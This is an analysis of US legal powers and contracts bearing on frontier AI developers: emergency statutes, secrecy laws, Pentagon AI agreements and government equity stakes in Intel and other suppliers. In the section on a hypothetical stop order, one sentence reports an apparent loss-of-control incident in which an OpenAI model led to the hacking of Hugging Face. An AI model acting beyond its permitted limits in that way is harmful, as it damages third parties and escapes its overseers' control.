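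The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Learning Resources and the limits of the foreign affairs paradigm* argues that the ruling undermines the habit of filling gaps in foreign-affairs statutes in the president's favor. That may overstate the ruling's effect. The majority expressly declined to define the limits of the power to regulate imports, and it described IEEPA's verbs as tools for sanctioning foreigners or "controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". A developer with customers abroad fits that description. IEEPA also includes the word "prohibit", and an order forbidding a sale is not a tax.

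The ruling would help a developer more if officials stretched a vague phrase to cover a new kind of target. No president had previously found a tariff power in IEEPA, and the majority treated this as strong evidence that the power didn't exist. A developer could make the same argument against an order to stop training a model in the United States, since IEEPA has no established use of that kind.

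### An order to stop training and surrender the weights

Suppose foreign investment funds, none of them under sanctions, own 15% of an American developer. The company is training a model in Texas on its own chips. The president declares an emergency over foreign theft of AI technology and orders the company to stop the training run and give its weights to the Commerce Department.

The declaration would probably survive, because courts rarely second-guess a president's judgment that an emergency exists. Theft by a foreign government would also count as a foreign threat. The president would have more trouble if his real concern was that the developer might lose control of the model, because that threat starts inside an American company. The Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* mentions such an incident at OpenAI, which led to the hacking of another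 company, Hugging Face.

The stop order most likely fails at the next step, which requires a foreign interest in the property. The funds own shares in the company, but the company itself owns the chips and the weights. In *Dole Food v. Patrickson* (2003), a case about a different statute, the Supreme Court applied the ordinary rule that shareholders do not own a corporation's assets.

The government's best answer is *Global Relief Foundation v. O'Neill* (2002). The Treasury had frozen the assets of an Illinois charity, and a federal appeals court held that IEEPA can cover an American corporation's property if foreigners have a beneficial interest in it, even if they do not hold legal title. But the charity had raised money to help people abroad, whereas a minority investor in a developer has no particular claim on its chips. If a 15% shareholding were enough, a single foreign-owned share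 might be too, and the president could use IEEPA on almost any large listed company. After the tariff ruling, a court would probably expect clearer statutory language before accepting so broad a power.

The stop order could be valid if the developer were training the model under contract for a foreign government. That government would have an interest in the work itself, so the president could plausibly prohibit the transaction. The exemption for informational materials would not help the developer much, because a training run in Texas is neither an import nor an export.

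Another problem with the demand for the weights is that the general power to "direct and compel" a "transfer" does not appear to let the government keep what it makes people transfer. If it did, Congress would have had no need to add a separate power of confiscation in 2001, let alone to limit it to attacks and hostilities. The government would argue otherwise and cite *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), in which the Supreme Court upheld orders making banks transfer frozen Iranian assets as part of the deal that freed the American hostages. But those assets belonged to Iran, and the United States was not taking them for itself.

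Courts would probably uphold more limited orders aimed at the funds. The president could freeze their shares, stop them from buying more, and make the company report what it knows about the funds. He could also prohibit dealings with particular foreign customers, subject to the exemptions.

The Treasury might do more damage by freezing assets while it investigates, which the 2001 amendments also allow. It froze the assets of Global Relief, a charity, before reaching a final conclusion about it. A developer that couldn't pay its staff or electricity bills would be under great pressure to settle, even if it expected to win in court. The developer would have some protection, because a federal judge in Ohio ruled in 2009 that the Treasury had violated the Constitution by freezing the assets of another charity, KindHearts, without a warrant or adequate notice. The Treasury would still need to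 show a foreign interest in the property.

### Networks, patents and nuclear secrets

Four other laws, each covering a narrow subject, give the government power over technology or information whether or not a foreigner has an interest in it.

Section 606 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close communications facilities or put them under the control of a government department, which must compensate the owners. The president can use this power over radio stations after proclaiming any national emergency, but over wire facilities only after proclaiming a war or the threat of one. Congress does not have to declare war first. President Franklin Roosevelt invoked the section on December 10, 1941, to let a defense board arrange government control or closure of radio stations.

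The act's definition of wire communication includes equipment and services incidental to a transmission, so the definition arguably covers the network links between a data center and its customers. If the president closed those links, customers could not use the data center's models over the internet. Its computers could probably go on training models, because the section covers communications, not computing. No president has tried to apply the section to the internet, and the owners would have a strong argument that Congress was thinking of telephone and telegraph companies.

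The government can use the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 only when someone applies for a patent. If a defense agency decides that publishing the invention would harm national security, the patent office must withhold the patent and order the applicant to keep the invention secret. The order lasts up to a year, and the office can renew it. An applicant who willfully discloses the invention can go to prison for up to two years. Owners can claim compensation for damage the order causes. In 1978 the National Security Agency obtained a secrecy order on an encryption device that George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had tried to patent. The government withdrew the order within months after public protest.

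That case shows that a secrecy order can cover a civilian's work in computing. But a developer can avoid the act by not applying for a patent. Most of a frontier developer's valuable methods are trade secrets, so an order would forbid the company to publish methods it already planned to keep secret.

The Atomic Energy Act covers more, because it applies automatically. It defines "restricted data" as all data, except what the government has declassified, on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, or the use of that material to produce energy. The government reads this definition as applying no matter who produced the data. Lawyers call such information "born secret".

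The government tested that reading in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had used only public sources and interviews, but a federal judge temporarily stopped publication. The government dropped the case six months later, after other publications had printed similar information, so no higher court decided whether the law is constitutional.

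If a model could produce a workable design for a nuclear weapon, the government could claim that its answers contained restricted data. It might then ask a court to stop the developer from releasing the model, and could argue that the weights also contained the data. The developer could train the model to refuse questions about weapon design, or remove the relevant material from the training data. The definition of restricted data does not cover a model's skill at writing software or finding security flaws, which are closer to the dangers that worried officials in 2026.

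Section 1498 of Title 28 of the U.S. Code applies even without an emergency. If the government uses a patented invention or copies a copyrighted work without permission, the owner can sue for compensation but can't get an injunction. The same rule protects contractors acting with the government's authorization. Around 1960, the Defense Department used this protection to buy the antibiotic tetracycline from foreign manufacturers without a license from Pfizer, which held the patent.

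A government contractor could use a developer's patented training method in the same way, or copy software that the government already had. But Section 1498 doesn't require a developer to hand over anything it keeps secret, and it probably doesn't apply to weights, since copyright probably doesn't protect them. The law would remove one legal obstacle for a government lab that wanted to build its own model, but the lab would still have to find the computers, data and staff.

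### Do these laws add up to control?

Emil Michael, vice chair of a White House task force on superintelligence, has claimed that the executive branch already has a wide range of tools and will probably use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate", according to the Cato Institute. The institute quotes him to warn that companies negotiating nominally voluntary agreements may be giving in to threats they can't fully assess.

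This argument holds even if courts reject some of these powers. A developer has to weigh the harm from a freeze, a lost customer or a long lawsuit, and officials who lose under one statute can try another. In *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, Heath (2026) makes the related criticism that Trump's 2026 executive order on AI rests on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking. Governors may also have emergency powers. The Cato Institute points out in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* that many state laws define disasters broadly enough to include "man-made" events and let governors commandeer private property.

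In a declared war, the president could combine federal powers to take foreign investors' shares, cut a model off from its users and, under the Defense Production Act, put military orders first. The developer's American owners would keep their shares but might have little freedom in running the business.

In peacetime, the better argument is that Congress did not write these laws to run a domestic software company. IEEPA requires a foreign interest, a secrecy order requires a patent application, and restricted data must concern nuclear weapons or materials. Officials can combine the laws, but powers to freeze, close or withhold don't let them decide which model a company should train next. These powers are better suited to stopping a developer or frightening it into an agreement.

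Congress has passed no law for AI comparable to the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which put nuclear technology under government control. That act made a new federal commission the owner of all fissionable material in the country and of nearly all the plants that produced it.

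## Defense contracts with AI developers (July 2025 to May 2026)

In 2025 the Defense Department bought access to frontier models without issuing a rated order or declaring an emergency. On July 14, its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million (CDAO, 2025).

### What the four companies agreed to do

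OpenAI had signed in June, a month before the other three. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists those three as Anthropic, Google's public-sector subsidiary and AIQ Phase LLC, which appears to be xAI's contracting entity. All three were to "develop prototype frontier AI capabilities" for warfighting and for "enterprise" work (the department's ordinary business). The office was particularly interested in agentic workflows, in which a model uses software tools to carry out a series of steps. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon awards mega contracts to Musk-owned company, other firms* reports that Google's part included access to its own AI chips and to computing centers in the continental United States.

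The published notices do not give the government any say over what the companies train or release. At this stage, the companies set the conditions. OpenAI said the department and other agencies would have to follow its usage policies, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI lands $200 million Pentagon contract to develop AI for national security*.

### Other transaction agreements

The department used "other transaction" agreements, which Congress allows as an alternative to ordinary procurement contracts. Ordinary contracts must follow many federal rules on matters such as competition, accounting and audits. Other transactions are generally exempt from those rules, and officials can include, change or leave out particular terms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority*. A software company can therefore sign one without first building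 the accounting system that a traditional defense contractor needs.

The law still restricts when the department can use them. A prototype project must be directly relevant to making troops, or the equipment and systems they use, more effective. It must also meet one of several conditions listed in the Defense Acquisition University's *Contracting Cone*. For example, outside sources can pay at least a third of the cost, or a "nontraditional" defense contractor can take a significant part in the work. A nontraditional contractor is roughly one that has not recently done defense work under the full federal cost-accounting rules, so even a large technology company can qualify. The contract records for OpenAI and Anthropic cite the nontraditional contractor condition.

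Competitors also have less recourse. A company that loses a competition for an ordinary contract can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the GAO generally cannot hear protests over other transactions, except in disputes about whether an agency should have used one and in some multi-stage competitions.

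A prototype agreement can lead to a much bigger production deal. The Department of Defense's *Transactions Other Than Contracts, Grants, or Cooperative Agreements for Prototype Projects* (2024) confirms that the department can give the same company a production deal without another competition if it awarded the prototype agreement competitively and the company completed it successfully. The records list both OpenAI's and Anthropic's agreements as competed, so both could qualify.

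The Defense Department committed more than $16 billion through prototype agreements in fiscal year 2024 but couldn't say how many of them had led to production, according to GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements*. Officials told the auditors that the agreements allow less oversight of a contractor's costs, and that many projects switch to standard contracts once production starts.

### Why a ceiling is not a payment

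The $200 million ceiling is the most the department could pay under each agreement. At signing, the department obligated (legally committed) $1,999,998 to each company, about 1% of the ceiling. Obligations to all four companies totaled just under $8 million, compared with $800 million for the ceilings reported in headlines.

HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a page in a commercial database of federal awards, shows that by March 31, 2026, the department had extended OpenAI's agreement by a year, to June 2027, and added one dollar to its amount. The latest record for Anthropic's agreement, from August 2025, shows the original amount.

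These records don't cover all of the department's AI spending. In October 2025, U.S. Cyber Command made a separate $3.5 million agreement with OpenAI for "AI platform training" and obligated the full amount, according to HigherGov's *HB00012690001*. That was more than the department had obligated under OpenAI's $200 million agreement. Agencies can also pay for a model indirectly, by buying another company's software that includes it.

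Small first obligations are also normal under ordinary defense contracts. On the day of the AI awards, the Air Force announced a $464 million contract to maintain a base in Oklahoma and obligated $15,000. Google's contract to supply the Pentagon with cloud computing has a $9 billion ceiling, and the department obligated nothing when it signed, according to AFCEA's *Google Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability Contract*. The low figure for the AI awards means that the companies could not count on receiving $200 million, but it doesn't show that the Pentagon had lost interest in AI.

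### From $1 subscriptions to classified networks

Civilian agencies paid almost nothing at first. In August 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole government, announced an agreement for Anthropic to offer Claude to all three branches for $1 (GSA, 2025). Google offered Gemini for $0.47, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump's GSA seals major Google contract offering Gemini AI to agencies*. In September, xAI offered Grok for $0.42 per organization.

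These were introductory prices. Anthropic's offer ran until August 10, 2026, and the following month GSA announced that discounted usage-based pricing would replace OpenAI's. Software companies often sell this way, hoping that customers will pay more once their staff are used to the product, and the government risked becoming dependent in the same way.

Classified work had started earlier. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, by Harris and Cho, reports that Anthropic claimed in June 2024 to be the first AI company to put frontier models on the government's classified networks. Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025) reports that Microsoft services running OpenAI's models also had approval at the highest classification level months before OpenAI signed its own Pentagon agreement.

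Even so, the military came to rely on Claude in particular. Until late February 2026, the department and other security agencies used it for intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026). They accessed it partly through Maven, a military data platform built by the software company Palantir. The Congressional Research Service (2026) cites reports that American forces used Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

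The Pentagon then made agreements with Anthropic's competitors for classified work. It reached a deal with xAI in February 2026 and with OpenAI days later, as its relationship with Anthropic broke down over permitted uses. Google's deal allowed "any lawful government purpose", according to a Reuters report carried by Hiru News (*Pentagon reaches agreements with leading AI companies*).

On May 1, the department announced agreements with eight companies: SpaceX (which by then owned xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* says the companies will deploy their AI for "lawful operational use" on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. Level 6 covers secret data, and Level 7 is a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems.

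The agreements were less complete than the announcement implied. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson told reporters some companies were already on contract while others were still finalizing details. The department gave no start date and did not say how much, if anything, it was paying.

In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat from Massachusetts, asked the defense secretary for the full text of all eight agreements. She complained that the department had told Congress almost nothing beyond the "lawful operational use" standard (Warren 2026), and asked why it had chosen Reflection, a startup that had not yet publicly released a model.

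In 2025, OpenAI said that the government must follow the company's policies, but by May 2026 the Pentagon was describing the law as the limit. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company's February agreement reflected its bans on domestic mass surveillance and its requirement of human responsibility for the use of force. Without the agreement's text, outsiders can't tell whether the Pentagon accepted those limits as binding or merely agreed that existing law already covers them.

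### How much the money matters to Anthropic

Anthropic said in February 2026 that its run-rate revenue had reached $14 billion, and by May it had passed $47 billion, according to Harris and Cho. Run-rate revenue is what a company would take in over a year at its current pace, so actual revenue may be higher or lower. The table compares both figures with the agreement's ceiling and the roughly $2 million the department obligated at signing.

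| | At $14 billion a year (February 2026) | At $47 billion a year (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million ceiling | 1.4%, or about 5 days of revenue | 0.4%, or about a day and a half |
| $2 million obligated | 0.014%, or about 75 minutes | 0.004%, or about 22 minutes |

Even this overstates the agreement's importance, because the ceiling covers two years of work. Spread evenly, the full amount would come to 0.7% of Anthropic's annual revenue at the February rate and 0.2% at the May rate. A threat to cancel the agreement would have put little financial pressure on Anthropic, since it could replace the lost income with a few days of ordinary sales.

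The same sum could matter much more to a smaller company. Reflection had no released model to sell in May 2026, so a defense contract could be a large part of its early income and help it raise money from investors.

### Influence that doesn't show up in revenue

Employees who handle classified information need security clearances, and their company needs a facility clearance. The government grants both and can withdraw them. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court said that nobody has a right to a clearance, and judges have since been reluctant to question the government's clearance decisions.

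A facility clearance can also affect how a company is run. If foreign investors have enough influence over the company, the government can require safeguards before granting the clearance. These range from limits on what those investors may see to a board of cleared Americans who vote the foreign owners' shares. A developer with large foreign shareholders might have to accept some of these safeguards to do classified work itself. It could avoid many of them by supplying its model through a company that already has clearance, such as Palantir or a cloud provider.

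Developers also learn things from classified work that they can't learn elsewhere, such as how their models perform on real intelligence problems. In July 2025, the Pentagon said the partnerships would help the companies understand national security needs. A developer that loses access stops learning these things while the competitors that take over the work learn them, and its staff with security clearances may move to those competitors.

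The largest effect may be on other contractors. If a defense company builds a product around one developer's model and the Pentagon then bars that model, the company has to replace it or risk losing its own contract. When the administration turned against Anthropic in February 2026, some defense contractors stopped using Claude and others waited, according to Harris and Cho. Officials can therefore threaten sales far beyond the $200 million agreement, though no public figure shows how much of Anthropic's revenue comes from defense contractors. Its run-rate revenue more than tripled between February and May, during the dispute, so any losses were small compared with its growth elsewhere.

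### Ordinary purchases, or the start of dependence?

There is a strong case for treating all this as ordinary procurement. The companies signed voluntarily, the known payments were very small, and the military buys software from thousands of firms without anyone calling it nationalization. The department also has a practical reason to want several suppliers. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in May that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", according to Breaking Defense.

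Someone worried about soft nationalization would point out that in less than a year, the developers went from prototype agreements to classified military networks, and the stated limit on use changed from company policy to whatever the law allows. Competition among suppliers can also put pressure on developers, because each company that accepts the broader standard makes it harder for the next one to refuse. Warren cites reports that officials hoped the May agreements would push Anthropic to drop its restrictions.

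Evidence up to May 2026 suggests that the government depended on the developers more than they depended on it. Anthropic could lose its agreement and keep growing, whereas the military had built Claude into work it considered critical. Even after the administration tried to ban Anthropic from government work, the National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's unreleased Mythos model. The May agreements made the Pentagon less dependent on any single developer, so a refusal by one of them would disrupt the government less.

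They also gave the Pentagon a reason to oppose merging the developers into a single project. It can switch suppliers only while the developers remain separate, and a single project would recreate the dependence on one partner that Michael had complained about.

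## Government stakes in Intel and other suppliers (from August 2025)

A month after the Pentagon's first round of AI awards, the government agreed to take a stake in the chipmaker Intel. Developers need advanced chips to train frontier models, and factories in Taiwan make more than 90% of the most advanced ones. Intel is the only US-based company that can make such chips, according to *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. Earlier that summer, the government had made deals with a steelmaker and a mining company, and it has since announced dozens more, mostly with suppliers of chips, minerals and energy.

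### How the government got its Intel shares

On August 7, 2025, President Trump posted a demand that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his past ties to China. Intel had lost more than $22 billion since the end of 2023, according to Value the Markets' *Trump turns $11.1B in US government funds into a 10% stake*. Tan wrote a public letter professing his loyalty to the United States and met Trump at the White House, where Trump suggested that Intel give the government a 10% stake. "He walked in wanting to keep his job," Trump said later, according to Michigan Public's *Intel will give the U.S. government a 10% stake, Trump says* (2025). The two sides announced a deal on August 22.

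This looks like jawboning, since Trump got the shares without issuing an order. But Tan also had business reasons to agree. Intel had repeatedly delayed a new factory in Ohio, and the government might have been able to take back grants if the company missed its commitments.

The government put no new money into the Intel deal. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), filed with the securities regulator on August 25, puts the total at $8.87 billion. About $5.7 billion was unpaid grant money from the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidizes chip factories in the United States. The other $3.2 billion was for Secure Enclave, Intel's program to make secure chips for the military. Trump claimed the country "paid nothing for these shares", according to eNCA's *Trump, Intel announce deal giving US a 10% stake in chipmaker*. That is true only in the sense that the government had already awarded the money.

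In return, Intel agreed to issue up to 433.3 million shares, or 9.9% of the company, at an average price of $20.47, below the market price. It delivered 274.6 million shares to the Commerce Department on August 27 and put the other 158.7 million in escrow. Commerce receives the escrowed shares as the government makes the Secure Enclave payments. If the government never pays some of that money, for any reason, Commerce still gets half of the remaining shares for free and Intel cancels the rest.

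Commerce also received warrants, which give it the right to buy another 240.5 million shares, about 5% of the company, at a fixed price of $20 each. It can use them only if Intel stops owning at least 51% of its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, and they expire after five years. At Intel's closing share price of $93.74 on October 27, 2026, the warrants would have let the government buy about $22.5 billion of stock for $4.8 billion, at the expense of the other shareholders. The warrants therefore give Intel a strong reason not to sell the foundry, though it still can.

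The government has no seat on Intel's board and no right to information beyond what other shareholders get. It must vote for the board's nominees and proposals and against any that the board doesn't recommend. It can vote freely only on a few matters, such as a proposal that would break the agreement or seriously harm Intel's relationship with the government. The exception for harm to the relationship could be broad, because officials have a large say in what harms it.

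The government also gave up powers it already had. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) on the closing of the deal lists the grant conditions that Commerce removed, including construction milestones, workforce rules and a share of the cash that successful projects produced. The government had been able to withhold money if Intel missed a milestone, so although it now owned a tenth of the company, it had fewer ways to make Intel build anything. Some limits remained, such as those on expanding chip production in certain foreign countries and on spending grant money on share buybacks.

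### Whether Congress allowed the purchase

The administration did not publish a detailed legal basis for the Intel deal. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* reconstructs the likely argument. The CHIPS Act lets the Commerce Department give "financial assistance" to encourage investment in American chip factories, and it neither authorizes nor forbids taking shares in return. A separate provision lets the department make contracts and "other transactions" on terms it considers appropriate. The government would have to argue that buying shares is a form of financial assistance, a reading Lawfare considers expansive but not implausible.

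Critics can point out that Congress wanted factories, while the deal sped up payments to Intel and released the company from promises to build. Lawfare concludes that this probably violates the spirit of the law but not its letter. In the government's partial defense, Intel certified that it had already spent at least $7.865 billion on eligible projects, roughly the size of the whole grant. But the grant was supposed to support an expansion costing more than $100 billion, and that spending was only a small part of it.

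Congress also considered government shareholding when it funded the program in 2022. Senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren proposed requiring Commerce to take shares or warrants from companies that received grants, but the Senate never adopted their amendment. In the steel seizure case, a similar refusal by Congress counted heavily against Truman. The Senate's inaction should count for less here, because a senator could have opposed requiring Commerce to take shares while being willing to let it choose.

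The Government Corporation Control Act of 1945 is a smaller obstacle. It allows an agency to acquire a corporation "to act as an agency" only if a law specifically authorizes it. Justice Department lawyers in the 1990s appear to have thought this could rule out some share purchases, especially of controlling stakes. But the government's 9.9% stake in Intel is passive and far from control, and Intel isn't performing an agency's functions.

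A challenger could also cite the 2026 tariff ruling to argue that Congress expressly grants the power to take equity stakes. Congress authorized stakes in banks and carmakers during the 2008 financial crisis, and in 2018 it let the new Development Finance Corporation (DFC), which invests abroad, buy minority stakes. The CHIPS Act does not expressly authorize stakes. However, Intel signed a contract, unlike importers, who never agreed to pay the tariffs.

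Intel's consent also makes it hard to challenge the deal's legality in court. Intel is unlikely to sue over a deal it accepted, although it warned investors that a court, Congress or a later administration might find the deal "unauthorized, void or voidable". Lawfare suggests that a suit might come from a shareholder whose stake shrank, a competitor, or a company that lost a grant because it refused to give up shares, but all of them would face procedural hurdles.

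Members of Congress have begun to write rules for these stakes after the first deals were made. Reason's *Trump Keeps Taking Equity Shares of Private Companies* (2026) describes a Republican bill that would write the practice into law. The annual defense policy bill, still pending in August 2026, would expressly authorize the Pentagon to take stakes. Lincicome (2026), in *The Government's Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected*, sees that provision as a sign that the earlier deals lacked a clear legal basis. The provision is some evidence for his view, but Congress sometimes confirms an existing power just to settle a dispute about it.

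### US Steel's vetoes and MP Materials' price guarantee

The government got much more say over US Steel without buying any of it. To take over the company, Japan's Nippon Steel needed clearance from the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies that reviews foreign acquisitions for security risks. The committee can negotiate conditions, and the president can block a purchase if they don't satisfy him. In June 2025, Trump let the takeover proceed in exchange for a golden share.

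According to the Washington Examiner's *List* and Lawfare, the golden share lets the government veto decisions to:

- change the company's name or move its headquarters
- move its legal home outside the United States
- reduce or delay certain planned investments
- close factories or move jobs

The Trump administration used this power in September 2025 to stop US Steel from ending production at a plant in Illinois. Cato Institute's *Year America Went Kinda Socialist* points out that the share carries no direct financial interest. The government can therefore overrule a business decision without bearing any of the cost as an investor.

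The committee has broad legal power to negotiate conditions, and the statute doesn't forbid a golden share. But that power applies only when a foreigner is buying into an American company, and the buyer can always abandon the deal. The government couldn't use this power to demand vetoes from an AI developer that was raising money only from Americans.

The Defense Department also gained influence over MP Materials, which runs the country's only rare-earth mine, by investing $400 million in its preferred stock. Ehsan (2026) reports in *Trump's Washington Is Now a Shareholder in 40 Companies* that the stock pays a 7% dividend and that the department can convert it into ordinary shares at $30.03 each. The department also received a warrant for 11.2 million shares at the same price. Converting all the stock and exercising the full warrant would give it about 15% of the company.

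MP Materials also got a guaranteed minimum price for some of its rare earths and a promise that the department would buy the magnets it plans to make. If the market price falls below the minimum, the department pays the difference. This protects the company against Chinese producers, who dominate the market and can push prices so low that mines elsewhere lose money.

The price guarantee probably gives officials more influence than the shares do. The department is MP Materials' main shareholder, its customer and the guarantor of its prices, so the company's managers have good reason to listen to it even on matters where it has no formal vote. An AI developer would be in a similar position if the government guaranteed to buy most of its computing time, but the leading developers currently get the overwhelming majority of their revenue from private customers.

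### The government's share of chip sales to China

The government took a share of revenue, rather than stock, from Nvidia and AMD. Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train frontier models, and AMD is its main American competitor. In April 2025, the administration began requiring licenses for less powerful AI chips that the two companies sold to China. In August, it agreed to grant the licenses if the companies paid the government 15% of their revenue from those sales. CSIS notes that such an arrangement can earn the government money much as stock would.

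Under the Constitution, "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." In *United States v. U.S. Shoe* (1998), the Supreme Court applied this ban to a harbor charge based on the value of exported cargo. It rejected the government's claim that the charge was a fee for port services, because the amount did not fairly match the services exporters used. A 15% share of revenue would be harder to defend, since the companies get only permission to sell in return. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also bars the government from charging a fee to consider a license application.

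The government would have a weak case that the payment was voluntary and therefore not a tax, because anyone can avoid an export tax by not exporting. Both companies preferred selling to China over suing, so no court ruled on the August arrangement.

In January 2026, Commerce published a rule allowing case-by-case approval of exports of some more powerful AI chips to China. The administration set a rate of 25% and collected it through an import tariff, which Trump imposed that same week under a national-security trade law. Most of the chips come from Taiwan, and the rule required testing in the United States before they could go on to China, so they would incur the tariff. Chips bound for American data centers were exempt. Mint describes the rule as giving the government a share of the proceeds, but its estimate of 15–20% is too low.

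The constitutional ban on export taxes does not literally cover an import tariff, and this tariff did not rely on IEEPA. A challenger could still argue that a tariff on chips only passing through the country is an export tax in practice. Whatever a court decides, the arrangement gives the government a financial interest in sales that its export controls are supposed to limit.

### How many companies, and how much money

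No agency publishes a full list of the government's stakes, so outside groups keep their own. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank, runs a tracker called *Washington's Growing Portfolio*. The Cato Institute, which opposes the stakes, keeps another. Their totals differ, and both have risen quickly.

| Who reported it | When | Deals or companies | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | February 2026 | not given | about $10 billion |
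| CFR | July 2026 | 30 deals | $26.7 billion |
| CFR, later edition | October 2026 | 43 deals | about $30 billion |
| Cato | late 2026 | 41 companies | not given |
| Observer | December 2026 | 49 deals | $30.8 billion |

The October figures come from Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*, and Cato's count of 41 comes from CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The highest figure appears without a source in an Observer opinion article. That article covers the same four agencies as CFR's tracker and uses the same category, "equity and quasi-equity", so the figure may well come from a later edition of the tracker.

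DFC deals probably account for most of the gap between 41 and 49. Cato leaves them out because Congress authorized the DFC to buy shares years before Trump's second term, according to The National's *What's inside the Trump administration's $27bn portfolio?* (2026). CFR includes them and had counted six by July. Cato's *Government Ownership Dashboard* also covers only stakes in American companies, while CFR's list includes a Brazilian mining company.

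The dollar totals are harder to reconcile. The larger ones probably include loans and other support that came with the shares. For example, half of the 16 deals in metals, minerals and natural resources that Mint describes include loans. CSIS counted only federal funds committed in exchange for shares, and Intel accounted for most of its $10 billion. The law firm Skadden reached a similar figure for 2025, about $10.5 billion in shares and warrants, and counted roughly $30 billion in loans, loan guarantees and related financing separately. The government made further deals after February, including a $1 billion investment in a missile-engine business and a $1 billion commitment to IBM for quantum computing, but these are far too small to explain a difference of $20 billion.

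Both kinds of count overstate what the government owns, because they include deals that have only been announced. On October 22, 2026, Commerce signed letters of intent, which precede final agreements, with four companies for $389 million in research awards in exchange for non-voting stakes. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*, describes nine quantum-computing deals as closer to preliminary term sheets, and most had not closed by late October.

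### The argument over government shareholding

Administration officials say taxpayers should profit when public money helps a company succeed. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, called the Intel purchase "a down payment on a sovereign wealth fund", a state-owned investment fund. Intel's share price has strengthened their argument. Ehsan calculates that the government's shares, including those in escrow, were worth about $40.6 billion on October 27, 2026. If the government had given Intel the money as ordinary grants, it would have had only a claim on part of the cash from successful projects.

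That profit exists only on paper, though, and depends on one company. Mint reports that the stake was worth as much as $61 billion before a sharp fall in Intel's shares. Lincicome argues that the government can't easily take its profit, because private investors would sell too, and that its other investments have returned little. He is right that the gains are concentrated, but his claim that the government can't easily sell is less certain, since it sold its holdings in banks and General Motors from the 2008 financial crisis without ruining those companies. Since August 2026, Commerce has been free to sell Intel shares through large public offerings.

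The administration also defends the stakes as a way to secure supply. CSIS argues that private investors won't fund factories and mines that must compete with heavily subsidized foreign ones, and that a government stake can encourage them to invest. This argument is strong for rare earths, because China refines most of the world's supply. But MP Materials' price guarantee matters more than the stake there, and the Defense Department could have offered it without buying shares. Intel was already due to receive the money as grants, so the stake can have helped mainly by signaling support. Private investment did follow, though Lincicome notes that Intel's foundry business was still losing large sums a year later.

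Critics worry most about the government regulating companies that it partly owns. Tad DeHaven, a Cato analyst, compared it to a referee having a personal stake in the teams, in comments to CBS News. Lincicome cites reports that Trump and his commerce secretary pressed Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, to have Intel make Apple's chips when Cook asked for a tariff exemption in August 2025. Apple got the exemption, and in June 2026 Trump announced a deal between Apple and Intel. Two months later, neither company had confirmed it. Roytburg adds that accounts in Trump's name began buying Intel shares in March 2026. Nobody has alleged insider trading, and the White House says a trust run by Trump's children manages his assets.

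Critics also object that Congress never approved the program. When Congress authorized the 2008 bank rescue, it created a special inspector general and an oversight panel to oversee the spending. No equivalent bodies oversee the current stakes, and no budget document records the rise in Intel's value. Congress did, however, raise the DFC's investment ceiling from $60 billion to $205 billion and widen its power to take stakes, according to CFR's *How the Government Invests*, so the objection is stronger against Commerce and the Pentagon than against the DFC.

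Critics disagree about whether the government has asked for too much or too little. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*, calls the stakes "bids for control, without an exit strategy". The Observer article criticizes officials for giving Intel billions without the information rights and vetoes that a private investor would demand. Each criticism fits some of the deals, because their terms vary widely.

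### What a passive stake controls

Trump claimed that the United States "fully owns and controls" 10% of Intel. The government owns the shares, but Intel's board effectively controls most of the votes that come with them. This strengthens Intel's managers against other shareholders, because the government would normally have to support the existing directors if a dissatisfied investor tried to replace them.

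Officials can still influence Intel, mostly through powers other than share ownership. Trump got Tan to the White House before the government owned any Intel shares, and the pressure on Apple came from tariffs. Owning shares may give officials another reason to use such powers on Intel's behalf, which could affect its customers and competitors more than Intel itself.

A frontier AI developer that sold the government shares on Intel's terms could still decide what to train and when to release it. To control those decisions, the government would need vetoes like those it has at US Steel, but over model releases or training runs. It would also need something to offer in return. Intel wanted its grant money and Nippon Steel needed permission to take over US Steel, but a developer that can raise billions from private investors has less reason to accept such terms.

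## The Genesis Mission and other federal science programs (from November 2025)

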